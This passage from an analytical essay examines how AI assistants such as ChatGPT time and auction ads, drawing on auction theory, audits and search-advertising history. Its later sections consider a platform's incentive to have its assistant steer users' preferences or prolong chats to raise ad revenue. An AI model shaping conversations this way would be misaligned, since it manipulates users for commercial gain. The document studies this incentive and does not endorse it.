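The platform waits longest when the bids are equal, because it loses little by switching to the other ad. When one bid is much higher than the other, the second ad is a poor fallback and waiting mainly risks losing the user. Both situations occur in search advertising. In a sample of search ads, *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) finds that the average ratio of the second-highest to the highest bidding score is under 0.1 for some keywords and close to 0.9 for others. If bids in assistants varied as much, a first-price platform with these rates of leaving and learning would wait on some topics and sell immediately on others.

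The difference in timing therefore holds only if the platform learns quickly compared with how soon people leave. When *r*/λ is at least 1 − *p*, a first-price platform sells at once whatever the bids, so both formats run the auction at the same moment and earn the same on average. If nobody leaves, second price earns 1/*p* times as much as first price. Banchio and colleagues prove that second price still earns more if the leaving rate is low enough, but they could not solve for the bids between these two extremes, where advertisers can shift the timing of a first-price auction too.

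In the later model by Alaei, Makhdoumi and Malekian, waiting is most useful when the advertised products differ a lot, because a poor match is then worse, according to the Fuqua School of Business. Waiting would therefore help more with the city hotel and the beach resort than with two similar hotels on the same street.

Both models assume that the ads themselves don't affect whether users leave, but an annoying ad may drive people away for good. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) account for this in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, which models repeated use by people who may come back, drift away or subscribe. The best policy in their model is a cutoff rule that shows an ad only if the immediate income exceeds the long-term value of an answer without one, so some conversations should have no ads at all.

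### Can a platform promise when it will choose?

An advertiser can see the clicks it gets and what it pays for them, but not the conversation, what the platform had learned from it, or the auctions the advertiser lost because they were run at a moment that suited the platform. Counting the messages before an ad appears would not show when the auction took place, because the platform could choose an ad after the first message and display it after the third.

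An auctioneer can manipulate prices as well as timing. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't gain by breaking the rules in ways no single bidder could detect. A sealed-bid second-price auction is not credible. In the earlier example, the city hotel bid $3 and owed $2. The platform could charge it $2.90, and the hotel wouldn't know because it can't see the resort's bid. In a first-price auction, the winner knows it should pay exactly what it bid. Akbarpour and Li prove that, among the best auctions in which each bidder bids once and only the winner pays, first price is the only credible one. *Learning to Bid in Non-Stationary Repeated First-Price Auctions* (2025) connects manipulation of second-price auctions with the switch to first price that Google, Yahoo and Xandr made in display advertising.

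First-price auctions lose this protection when the seller has private information that affects the terms of sale. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows this for a seller whose costs are secret. In its example, each of two bidders values an object at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7. A seller with a cost of 0 should tell both bidders that the reserve is 1. But if it tells one bidder this and receives a bid of 1.67, it can then falsely tell the other that its cost is 0.7 and the reserve is 2. Half the time the second bidder pays 2, and otherwise the seller can still accept the 1.67 bid, so it earns 1.83 on average. Neither bidder notices, but bidders who expect this trick bid less, and the seller ends up worse off. Publicly announcing the reserve or the timing of offers would make the auction credible again.

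An assistant's platform is in a similar position, since it alone knows what the user has said. The benefit of committing to a time depends on the auction format. Under first price without a reserve, a believable promise to sell at the start doubles revenue in the uniform example. Under first price with the best reserve, a commitment would add nothing, because the platform already wants to wait, which is optimal. Under second price with a reserve or with several advertisers, promising a time that did not depend on the bids would make truthful bidding safe again, since no advertiser could change when the auction ran by changing its bid. A second-price platform with the best reserve could then earn as much as a first-price one by promising to wait, but it would be tempted to break that promise whenever it received two high bids.

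### What the models leave out

The difference in timing between the two formats depends heavily on advertisers having to bid before the conversation begins. If their software could follow the chat and revise the bids, the city hotel would know that the resort was no longer a threat once a user had ruled out beaches. It would then cut its first-price bid to the reserve, or almost to zero if there was none. A first-price platform that waited would therefore lose competition between bidders, just as a second-price platform does. In the two-advertiser model with bad news and no reserve, the platform would sell immediately in both formats.

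The timing models also don't cover conversations with more than one ad. *LERA* (2026), a design for placing ads in chatbot replies, divides a dialogue or a long answer into segments. Before each segment, the system runs a new auction based on the user's request and the text so far, with the option of inserting no ad. A platform using this design could sell one ad at turn one and another at turn six instead of choosing between early and late. Advertisers would have less reason to bid high at turn one if they expected a better-informed auction later. The platform could also learn about the user's interests from their response to the early ad, for example if they ignore one for a beach resort.

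They also take what the user says as given. The platform decides when to stop gathering information, but they don't model how its assistant's questions affect what it learns and how fast.

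## How do assistants choose and time ads today?

ChatGPT sells its ads in a second-price auction, and in the two-advertiser model a platform using that format shows an ad as soon as it can. The first ads in ChatGPT did appear early, although some people had predicted that ads would come only after a longer exchange. Staff at the marketing company Adthena asked how best to book a weekend away and saw Expedia ads under the first reply, according to MediaPost's *Marketers Starting To Identify First ChatGPT Ads*. This doesn't confirm the theory, because a platform might put ads there just to reach users who never send a second message. Whether the theory applies depends on how and how often the system picks ads, and on how many advertisers compete.

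OpenAI (2026) began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. In May it introduced bids per click and Ads Manager, a self-service tool for advertisers (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). By 11 August it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). On 31 August it announced that tens of thousands of advertisers were using the platform and that ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, projected from the current pace (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). That is less than $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's more than 1 billion weekly users, though not all of them could see ads.

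### From a conversation to an ad

OpenAI described its ad system on 21 October 2026 in a post on its *Engineering* page, *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), published the next day, sets out the steps:

1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to find possible ads.
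2. A language model trained for this purpose interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
3. The system checks whether each candidate is eligible, relevant and likely to engage the user. It also applies targeting and policy rules, manages advertisers' budgets and removes duplicates.
4. An auction tool, not the language model, decides the placement and the price.
5. A last check can drop an ad that is unsuitable or that arrives too late to display.
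6. The ad appears below the reply, with a neutral introduction written by a different model.

For the user with a free week in May, the search might find hotels, resorts, airlines and luggage. The language model would then keep the ones that suit the conversation, and the auction would choose among those that passed the checks. The ad system uses separate services, models and code from the system that writes the reply, so a slow auction doesn't delay the reply.

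Advertisers help the search by writing context hints, which are short descriptions of the conversations, topics or keywords where their product may be relevant. A city hotel could write that it suits people who want to walk to museums. OpenAI warns advertisers that these hints are not exact-match keywords and don't guarantee that an ad will appear in a particular conversation. *CHO-Bench* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) tested how much hints help by ranking the same ad with and without them in over 1.19 million comparisons. Across its datasets, hints moved an ad up by 0.56 to 1.16 places on average. The study used its own ranking systems, not OpenAI's, and gave hints to only one ad at a time, so the advantage would probably shrink if every advertiser wrote good hints.

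OpenAI calls the auction "relevance-weighted", which suggests bids are weighted in a way similar to the quality-weighted bids described earlier. The known inputs are the context and intent of the conversation, the ad's title and text, the page it links to and the advertiser's hints. OpenAI's guide for advertisers doesn't give a formula for relevance or mention a reserve price. OpenAI says the aim is to maximize value for both advertisers and users, so the weight may include more than the probability of a click.

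The auction also has to handle advertisers who pay per view, pay per click, or have the system aim for conversions, such as sales or sign-ups. In March 2026, the ad-buying company StackAdapt offered some buyers ChatGPT ads for as little as $15 per thousand views, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. That is 1.5 cents per view, which a bid of $3 per click would match in value to the platform if users clicked the ad 0.5% of the time.

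The platform may also know a good deal about the user before the conversation starts. If ad personalization is on, OpenAI can draw on past chats and earlier interactions with ads, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that at launch OpenAI also used the person's location, and that users could turn personalization off, reset the data or clear their chat history. If the user planning a week in May had chatted about museums the month before, the system could favour the city hotel from the first message. Past chats therefore leave the platform less to learn by waiting to show an ad. OpenAI's guide mentions only "select signals" from a user's broader use of ChatGPT, without listing them or explaining how much they count.

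### What triggers an ad, and who sees one

ChatGPT can show an ad if the account is eligible, the conversation passes OpenAI's checks and a suitable advertiser wins the space. No particular word triggers one. OpenAI shows no ads to people on Plus, Pro or business plans, or to accounts it identifies as belonging to someone under 18. When it announced the test, OpenAI also ruled out ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. By October, it was using what it calls placement guardrails to keep ads out of conversations where the user seems emotionally vulnerable, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Some advertisers can also list phrases they don't want their ads to appear near.

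The boundaries of these topics are not obvious from outside. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a study by the search-marketing software company SE Ranking, found ads on 28.69% of healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode. The study used commercial prompts, so OpenAI may treat many of them as shopping questions rather than sensitive ones. It might, for instance, allow an ad next to a question about choosing a dentist but not next to one about a diagnosis.

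*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa, 5 August 2026) examined who gets the ads, using 91 accounts that posed as users from different income and racial or ethnic groups, with characteristics taken from real neighbourhoods. The accounts used 335 prompts in 127,801 conversations and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to *CHO-Bench* and *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* (Communicate Online). Retailers and information companies accounted for about 57% of the ads. Three of the four researchers published another paper on the subject in October, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026).

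Simulated accounts from poorer areas were more likely to get ads. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 in median household income, or about 18% for an extra $10,000. The pattern held across racial groups. The researchers found no statistically significant link with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out. They could not tell why income was linked to seeing ads. Advertisers may have targeted certain areas, or the accounts may have had different conversations, so the result is not evidence that OpenAI deliberately aims ads at people with less money.

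The researchers saw 2.8 ads per 100 conversations, far fewer than marketing companies report. Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, used data from the marketing platform Evertune and found that the rate varied by topic and was lowest, at 6.7%, for prompts about games. Ricardo Batista (2026), a co-founder of the data company cloro, gives the highest figure in *Ads in ChatGPT: reverse-engineering which ones get shown*.

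| Source | What it counted | Frequency of ads |
|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | 127,801 conversations by simulated US users | 2.8 ads per 100 conversations |
| Robinson | More than 400,000 replies in 12 categories, to June 2026 | 13% of replies |
| SE Ranking | More than 50,000 commercial prompts in 20 niches | 26% of prompts |
| Batista | One week of US replies, mostly to commercial prompts | 51% of replies |

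The companies' samples lean towards shopping, and the number of advertisers grew all year. None of these figures is a reliable estimate for an ordinary user, who asks about many things that nobody wants to place ads next to.

### Does an auction run at every turn?

It's unclear from OpenAI's guide for advertisers whether an auction runs at every turn. The available evidence suggests the system at least selects ads for individual replies rather than once for the whole conversation. Dropping an ad for arriving too late makes sense only if the ad belongs to a particular reply. Batista's company also finds ads attached to individual replies. In 5.1% of replies with an ad, OpenAI's servers send the same ad several times while the text is still appearing.

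Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Switching Advertisers On Load* (August 2026) describes ads that appeared briefly and were then replaced by another advertiser's. The system may have revised its choice as the reply developed, though the article gives a fault in the ad server as the probable cause. Even if the system considers an ad for every reply, it might reuse an earlier auction's result or skip the auction on some turns.

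An ad can also win the auction without being displayed. Cloro compares the ads that OpenAI's servers send with those that ChatGPT displays. Out of 3.25 million replies that came with an ad, about 13% displayed none. OpenAI's last check might account for some of these, but in a separate sample of 8,590 such replies, the servers had not marked any ads as hidden. Some ads may also arrive too late to be displayed. Cloro's method may explain some of the gap too, since its software times out on pages that load too slowly.

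About 4% of ChatGPT replies with ads come with more than one advertiser, but ChatGPT usually displays only one of them. Batista found that the answer names the displayed brand 61% of the time and the dropped brand 4% of the time. In 45 cases the answer named exactly one of the two brands, and ChatGPT displayed that brand's ad in 43 of them. These figures come from only about 75 replies. They also describe an unusual situation, since SE Ranking found that in 96% of placements the answer doesn't cite the advertiser as a source.

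If the pattern holds up, a change in how the assistant words its answers could change which advertiser gets the space, even though OpenAI has promised that ads don't influence the answers. A simpler explanation for at least some of the pattern is that a question about sales software may lead both the assistant and the ad system to the same well-known company, without either affecting the other.

### How many ads can one conversation carry?

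OpenAI's guide lists no limit on ads per conversation. At one ad per reply, a ten-reply conversation could in principle carry ten ads. If Robinson's rate of 13% applied to every reply, it would carry 1.3 on average, with more in conversations about shopping.

OpenAI is also testing ways to show more in each ad space. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* describes a test that puts several advertisers in a single sponsored unit and sells the places by second-price auction. If some places in the unit are better than others, then, as on a search page with several ad positions, bidding one's true value is not always best. Digiday describes a carousel that draws products from retailers' listings. OpenAI's system, not the advertiser, decides whether to show a carousel or a single ad.

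In *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), OpenAI announced a visual ad format that it would test in the United States from October 2026. Initially, these ads appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. The system therefore has to choose the ad before the user sees the image, and shows it while the user has nothing else to look at.

Users can press a button to ask ChatGPT about an ad they have seen. This gives the model access to the ad, so it can assess the product using information it has about the user, according to MediaPost's *Simo: How OpenAI Ads, Adult Mode Will Work*. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, expected this to reinforce the assistant's neutrality.

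In September 2026, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which it announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. The city hotel's agent could ask about dates, budget and rooms after the click, when the user already knows they are talking to an advertiser's agent. The hotel could then show its ad on the basis of a rough match and learn the details later. This would weaken the incentive to have ChatGPT itself collect all those details first, although better matches before the click would still be worth more to advertisers.

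### What other companies do

OpenAI's competitors also run ads. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* lists them in Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts* gives a rate for AI Mode from earlier research by SE Ranking. Google has taken a different approach with Gemini, its separate assistant app, as Goldman (2026) reported in January in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*. eMarketer expects AI search to take 13.6% of US search ad revenue in 2029, up from 0.7%, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

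| Assistant | Advertising | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Mode | Ads within AI search, on 29.45% of commercial queries tested | 2026, Search Engine Land |
| Google Gemini app | No current plans for ads | January 2026, Goldman |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads within the assistant | Early 2026, Schneier on Security |
| Amazon Rufus | Ads within the shopping chatbot | Early 2026, Schneier on Security |
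| Perplexity | First experiments with ads in 2024; product cards and direct purchases by May 2026 | Schneier on Security; *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* |
| Meta AI | Chats help to target ads on Meta's social platforms | March 2026, *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns* |
| Anthropic's Claude | No ads beside conversations and no paid influence on replies | May 2026, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* |

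Meta uses text and voice conversations with its AI tools to target ads on its social media platforms, except in the United Kingdom, the European Union and South Korea. It has promised to exclude conversations about topics such as health, political views and sexual orientation, according to *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026).

Meta can therefore let a conversation finish and apply what it learned to later auctions elsewhere. It doesn't risk losing the sale if the user closes the chat, because the same person will probably open Instagram or Facebook again. Whether an ad appears early or late matters less to a company in this position, but the company still benefits if people reveal more.

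Outsiders know less about how these systems choose ads than about where the ads appear. Adblock Plus' *Ads in AI Report 2026* (2026), which includes hands-on tests of ChatGPT and Copilot, calls the process a black box for users. Adblock Plus makes ad-blocking software and so has an interest in that conclusion, but OpenAI's own guide also omits much of what an auction theorist would want to know.

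### How well does the model fit ChatGPT?

The assumption of standing bids fits OpenAI's ads well. An advertiser sets its maximum bid for a group of ads in advance, and OpenAI doesn't share conversations with advertisers, so the beach resort can't lower its bid when a particular user mentions museums. The second-price format fits too.

Automated bidding is harder to classify because OpenAI's software can respond to a conversation that the advertiser never sees. Suppose the software bids a fixed value for each sale, multiplied by its current estimate of the chance of a sale. Like a click probability, that estimate can't be expected to rise or fall on average, so the proof that a second-price platform gains nothing by waiting still works with two advertisers and no reserve. The proof can fail if the software also changes bids for other reasons, such as making a daily budget last until the evening.

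Repeated auctions depart further from the model, in which the platform has a single ad to show. A platform that selects an ad for each reply, as in the LERA design, doesn't have to choose between showing an ad early and showing it late. It has much less reason to delay an ad in either auction format, unless an early ad annoys the user or makes them less likely to click a later one.

What the platform learns about a user affects the price of each later ad, and whether this raises its revenue depends on how many close competitors are bidding. If a user turned out to like museums and only the city hotel and the beach resort were bidding, ChatGPT would earn less from the better-informed auction unless it had a reserve price. If five similar city hotels were bidding, it would probably earn more, because the user's interest in museums would make all five more attractive.

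### Is the market thin?

Even with tens of thousands of advertisers, few want to reach any one user. Several reports suggest that competition for ChatGPT's ad space is still weak in places. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* attributes OpenAI's deals with the two ad-technology companies to unused space, citing three people familiar with the deals. An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different but compatible reason, that advertisers could keep using the tools they already had, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels* (2026). Amazon had already started selling ChatGPT ads to selected US advertisers in September, according to *Amazon Owns the Buyer, OpenAI Owns the Moment* (Brinsa, 2026). In each case OpenAI still decides which ad runs, so the deals bring more bidders to its system without giving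 them control over timing.

However, unused ad space is weak evidence that advertiser demand is low. OpenAI deliberately leaves some space empty when the topic is sensitive or no ad is relevant enough. A reserve price would also leave some space unfilled.

Falling prices are also hard to interpret. StackAdapt's March offer of $15 was a quarter of the launch price, and The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* reported further cuts. Weak competition could explain the cuts, but the launch price may have been too high, and OpenAI was adding ad space faster than most advertisers could test it.

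SE Ranking found that about one ad in seven was unrelated to the prompt's topic. For prompts about news and politics, and for those about relationships, the share was more than half. This could happen when no suitable advertiser bids, since a poorly matched ad can then win. But an ad that looks irrelevant may match something the user said in an earlier chat, or have a less obvious link to the current one. For example, Lurie and colleagues saw ads for meal delivery next to the question "How can I build muscle?", where ChatGPT's answer discussed protein. The system may also be trying ads in unfamiliar contexts to learn who clicks them.

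In SE Ranking's data, the meal company Hungryroot had 80% of the food and drink ads, Booking.com had 63% of the travel ads and the broker Robinhood had 52% of the finance ads. All three shares are well above the 30.4% limit in Hummel and McAfee's result. Below that limit, better targeting raises revenue even when some bidders are stronger than others, but above it, targeting may not. The comparison is rough because a company can win most of the ads in a niche while facing close rivals in each auction. Its large share could also come from a larger budget or better hints.

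After removing duplicates from the academic audit's data, Zhang, Fei and Xiao found 109 queries that had drawn ads from at least two brands, with an average of ten different ads each. The original study used 335 prompts. These figures suggest that some questions attract many advertisers while others attract one or none. However, some of the other prompts may have been on topics where OpenAI allows no ads or where there was nothing to sell, and ads that appeared at different times may never have competed in the same auction. On topics with many advertisers, ChatGPT could earn more by learning exactly what a user wants. Where only one strong bidder remains, the same knowledge would improve the match but could lower the price, unless a reserve price kept it up.

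## Where does the comparison with search advertising fail?

Economists have studied search auctions for about twenty years, and their results would be useful here if assistants sell ads in much the same way. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, found that ChatGPT's first ads followed almost exactly the playbook Google had used 25 years earlier, with a sponsored link below the unpaid content. The similarities go beyond appearance, but some of the theory depends on features of search that a conversation lacks.

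### What carries over

*Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) describes how search engines sold ads at the time. When someone searched for "Hawaii", a travel agent who had bought that word got a link on the results page, clearly separate from the unpaid results, and paid if the user clicked it. Google already weighted bids by quality and used a second-price rule. Auctions of this type brought in over 98% of Google's $6.14 billion revenue in 2005. ChatGPT's auction has the same main parts, and MarTech's *A 7-step guide to running ads on ChatGPT* compares it to Google's Ad Rank.

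Search engines have already tried first-price auctions. In 1997 Overture, later part of Yahoo, began charging advertisers their own bid for each click. Edelman and colleagues give an example in which three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2 and compete for two places on a page. The $4 advertiser bids $2.01 to secure a place. The $10 advertiser then needs only $2.02 to take the top one, the $4 advertiser answers with $2.03, and the bidding continues. The system rewarded whoever had the fastest bidding software, and prices were volatile. Google avoided this in 2002 by charging each advertiser just over the bid below it. An assistant that used first-price auctions could have the same problem, because advertisers can revise their standing bids between conversations. But this kind of bidding war needs the same advertisers to compete repeatedly, which is less likely when every conversation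 is different.

Under the second-price rule, truthful bidding is the best strategy with one ad space but not always with several. Suppose in the same example the top place gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 100. If everyone bids truthfully under Google's rule, the top advertiser pays $4 a click and gains $6 × 200 = $1,200 an hour. In second place it would pay $2 a click and gain $8 × 100 = $800, so it has no reason to move. But if the second place got 190 clicks, the advertiser would gain $1,520 there and should bid below $4.

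Edelman and colleagues nevertheless found that if advertisers settle on bids at which none would rather swap places with the one above, the search engine earns at least as much as it would from an auction designed so that advertisers lose nothing by bidding truthfully. Hal Varian independently found the same equilibria and reported in 2006 that they described the prices in Google's auctions reasonably accurately. This work is directly relevant to the ad units with several advertisers that OpenAI is testing.

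The conflict of interest is old too. Google's founders, Brin and Page, described it as doctoral students in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998). Their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers, and they thought a search engine that took money for phone ads would struggle to justify that result to its advertisers. They had also noticed that a major search engine didn't return a large airline's homepage for searches of the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad tied to its name, which a better search engine would have made unnecessary. Similarly, an assistant that recommended the city hotel and linked to it might save the hotel the cost of an ad.

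Brin and Page expected ad-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". They worried most about small adjustments, such as a slight boost for friendly companies, because these would be very hard to detect. A few anecdotes don't establish how large such a bias would be, but the incentives they identified exist wherever a company sells ads beside its own advice.

### The choice of moment

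Banchio and colleagues describe time as the feature that conversations add to the standard search market. A search engine responds to a query with a page and either sells the ad space on it or leaves it empty, while an assistant can wait and show an ad later in the conversation.

But people also plan holidays over several searches. The user with a free week in May might search for "where to go in May", then "short flights to old cities", then "hotel near museums". A search engine has little reason to hold back ads until the last search, because it sells the ads on each page separately and, as Edelman and colleagues point out, unused ad capacity is wasted. Advertisers can also bid separately on each search, so the city hotel might bid nothing for the first phrase and $5 for the last.

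Banchio and colleagues' platform shows one ad per conversation and takes one bid from each advertiser. It therefore loses no other sales by waiting, and it, rather than the advertiser, decides which stage of the user's planning the bid applies to. This choice of when to show the ad makes such a platform different in kind from search. If an assistant picks an ad for each reply, as ChatGPT appears to, a conversation is more like a series of searches and the difference is only one of degree.

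### One recommendation instead of a list

A search for "hotel near museums" produces a page of links, so the user can compare a hotel's ad with its rivals and with the unpaid results. An assistant may name a single hotel, explain why it is suitable and show one ad underneath. This simplifies the auction, because advertisers no longer have to consider lower positions, but it also makes the advice harder for the user to judge. A regular visitor to the city may notice if a well-known hotel is missing from a list of twenty, but its absence from a recommendation of one would not seem odd.

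This difference has been shrinking from both sides. Google's AI Mode writes answers, and ChatGPT will produce a table of ten hotels if someone asks. Users can also question an ad in ChatGPT. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a blog post in which OpenAI's Fidji Simo presented this as a way to go beyond "static messages and links". A careful user could therefore compare more hotels in a chat than on a results page. The difference is one of degree, and its size depends on how many people bother to ask, which experiments would need to measure.

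### What people tell an assistant

OpenAI tells businesses that people share "richer context" in ChatGPT than keywords can capture. This is a sales pitch, but the holiday example makes it plausible. By the sixth message, the user has volunteered a $1,500 budget, their dates and an opinion of their last holiday, which is more than most people would type into a search box.

A large search company has other sources of information, though. *Meta delays its AI terms to November 20* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google let Gmail data shape ads in October 2026. A flight confirmation could reveal where someone is going, when, and with how many people, before they search for a hotel. With past searches as well, Google could know more about the holiday than an assistant would learn from a new user in six messages. The difference in how much information each has is therefore one of degree, and the assistant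 doesn't always have more.

People may also treat an assistant as an adviser, for example by asking whether they can afford a hotel, which would be a strange question to put to a search results page. Auction models have no separate term for this kind of trust. If it makes people more willing to click, it raises the click probability, and the platform earns more whether or not the hotel suits them. Users place some trust in search rankings as well, so this too is a difference of degree, but it makes a click weaker evidence that the ad was a good match.

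### Bidding on conversations that advertisers can't see

In 2006, search advertisers knew which words they were buying and a good deal about their competition. Yahoo showed them rivals' bids. Google didn't, but it estimated the position and cost per click for any bid, and Edelman and colleagues note that advertisers could infer their rivals' scores from these estimates.

ChatGPT's advertisers have much less information on which to base their bids. OpenAI's *Create ad groups for ChatGPT* recommends specific context hints, such as cushioned running shoes for beginners training for their first 5K. Because hints are not targeting rules, the city hotel can't place one bid for people who have just mentioned museums and another for people who have mentioned only May.

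Search advertising has also been moving toward giving advertisers less information and control. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, a set of slides, quotes a 2024 court opinion on two ways Google's text ads had become worse for advertisers: Google gave them less information about the searches that triggered their ads, and it no longer let them opt out of keyword matching, which extends an ad to searches that Google considers related. The remaining difference between search and assistants is again one of degree. Part of that difference protects users, since a report of the conversations behind each click would expose far more about them than a list of search terms.

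The same court case is the best evidence that advertisers can know an auction's format without knowing how the platform runs it. In August 2024, a federal court found that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in search text ads. According to the Justice Department's slides, the court also found that Google had profitably raised text-ad prices substantially above the competitive level.

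A platform can do this while keeping the second-price format. In the first hotel example, the resort bid $4 with a click probability of 5%, so the city hotel paid $2 a click. If the platform treats the resort's click probability as 7%, the resort's quality-weighted bid rises from 20 cents to 28 cents and the city hotel's price rises to $2.80. The city hotel still wins, and it still pays the lowest price that would have won under the platform's figures. Squashing, one of the adjustments at issue in the Google trial, worked in much the same way.

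In his September 2025 remedies decision, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to disclose auction changes, partly to stop it from raising prices by "secretly fine-tuning its ad auctions", as The Current reported. He did not require Google to give advertisers data on individual searches. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to report certain types of change periodically to the plaintiffs and a technical committee, and to either disclose each change publicly or explain why that is unnecessary. Google doesn't have to report experiments, which usually affect only a fraction of searches, but it must disclose any changes that result from them.

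The findings could still be overturned. In October 2026 Google asked an appeals court to reverse the monopoly ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The case also concerned Google's market power. A platform with less market power would risk losing advertisers if it raised prices, but it could still adjust its estimates without their knowledge. An assistant's platform can also change a price by running the auction at a different point in the conversation.

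### Who produces the signal

When someone types "hotel near museums" into a search box, the words they chose indicate what they want. An assistant, however, helps produce the information the platform uses to pick an ad. OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads* presents this as a benefit of the product, since ChatGPT can help users frame a decision and set their criteria.

The user with a free week in May has no destination in mind. If the assistant asks whether they prefer beaches or museums, they may say museums. If it asks how warm they would like the sea to be, they may picture a beach holiday and never mention museums. Suggesting three cities would lead to a different conversation from suggesting three islands. These questions and suggestions can draw out what the user already wanted (elicitation) or move them towards one choice (steering), and a single question can do both.

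Search engines also influence queries. They complete half-typed phrases, correct spelling and suggest related searches, and the results of one search affect what people look for next. When someone types "May holiday" and accepts the suggestion "May holiday beach", the search engine has supplied the most valuable word. The final judgment in the Google case requires Google to offer qualified competitors the features for correcting, modifying or expanding queries that it already supplies to other companies.

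A suggested search is a short phrase that the user can see and ignore. An assistant writes a question based on what the user has said so far and puts it in the middle of advice they asked for. It may also write more of the conversation than the user does. Its influence on any one choice may differ from that of search only in degree, but the platform has a different kind of source for what it learns about the user, because its own product helps write the conversation.

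None of this requires a commercial motive. A good human travel agent would also ask about beaches and museums. OpenAI separates its ad system from the system that writes replies to keep ads from influencing the replies. This doesn't remove the effect, because the reply still influences what the user says next, and the ad system reads the conversation.

The standard models leave out the assistant's influence on the conversation. Edelman and colleagues start with a keyword the user has already entered. In Banchio and colleagues' model, the conversation is a random process that depends only on interests the user had before the first message.

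### Which results can be reused

| Result | Does it apply to assistants? |
|---|---|
| In a second-price auction for one ad space, advertisers should bid their true value | Yes, if bids don't affect when the auction takes place |
| With several places, the search engine earns at least as much as from a truthful auction | Yes, for places sold together at one moment, if advertisers' bids have settled |
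| First-price and second-price auctions earn the same on average | Only under the textbook conditions, which include giving the ad to the same advertiser |
| Better targeting raises revenue if there are enough close rivals | Yes, if the assistant reveals what users want without changing it |
| With two advertisers and no reserve, a second-price platform gains nothing by waiting | Yes, on the same condition |

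The theory requires that bids have settled, which is less likely in an assistant. In search, a popular keyword comes up for sale many times a day, so advertisers can learn roughly what their rivals will pay. A bid in ChatGPT covers many kinds of conversation, and the rivals may differ in each. Varian's finding that the theory fitted Google's prices is therefore weak evidence that it would fit ChatGPT's.

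The last two rows carry a condition because of where the signal comes from. The proof that a second-price platform should sell at once requires the expected change in its estimates to be zero. That change is zero however well the assistant chooses its questions, as long as the answers only reveal what the user already wanted. With two advertisers and no reserve price, a second-price platform would earn nothing extra even from a perfect question.

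Steering breaks the proof because it changes the click probabilities that the platform is estimating. In the holiday example, museum-goers had a 1% chance of clicking the resort's ad at turn six, and beach-goers a 9% chance. Suppose the assistant describes the coast so well that museum-goers also become 9% likely to click the resort's ad, without losing interest in the city hotel. For these users, the runner-up's quality-weighted bid rises from 4 cents to 36. Averaged over both kinds of user, a second-price auction at turn six then earns 21 cents, compared with 5 cents when the conversation only revealed what people wanted. An auction at turn one earns 20 cents.

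## Does the value of waiting give a reason to change how the assistant talks?

If steering can raise what a conversation earns, a platform can profit from what its assistant says as well as from when it shows an ad. For this to change how the assistant talks, four premises have to hold:

1. The platform's revenue depends on what it learns about the user, how long they stay or what they talk about.
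2. The assistant's own messages affect those things.
3. The company's training, instructions or product decisions respond to revenue.
4. Nothing else, such as a loss of trust, costs the company more than it gains.

If all four premises are true, the way the assistant talks will tend to shift towards whatever earns more, even if nobody at the company intends it. But a premise can hold for only some changes. For example, a platform might gain a good deal from longer chats but nothing from extra questions.

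### What each change would be worth

Banchio and colleagues treat three numbers as fixed facts about a conversation: the rate λ at which it exposes a badly matched ad, the rate *r* at which users leave, and the probability *p* that an ad is a good match. Suppose the assistant can move them. The platform then has three separate incentives:

- Selection: ask more, so that the ad fits the user better. This raises λ.
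- Volume: prolong the chat, so that it has room for more ads. This lowers *r*.
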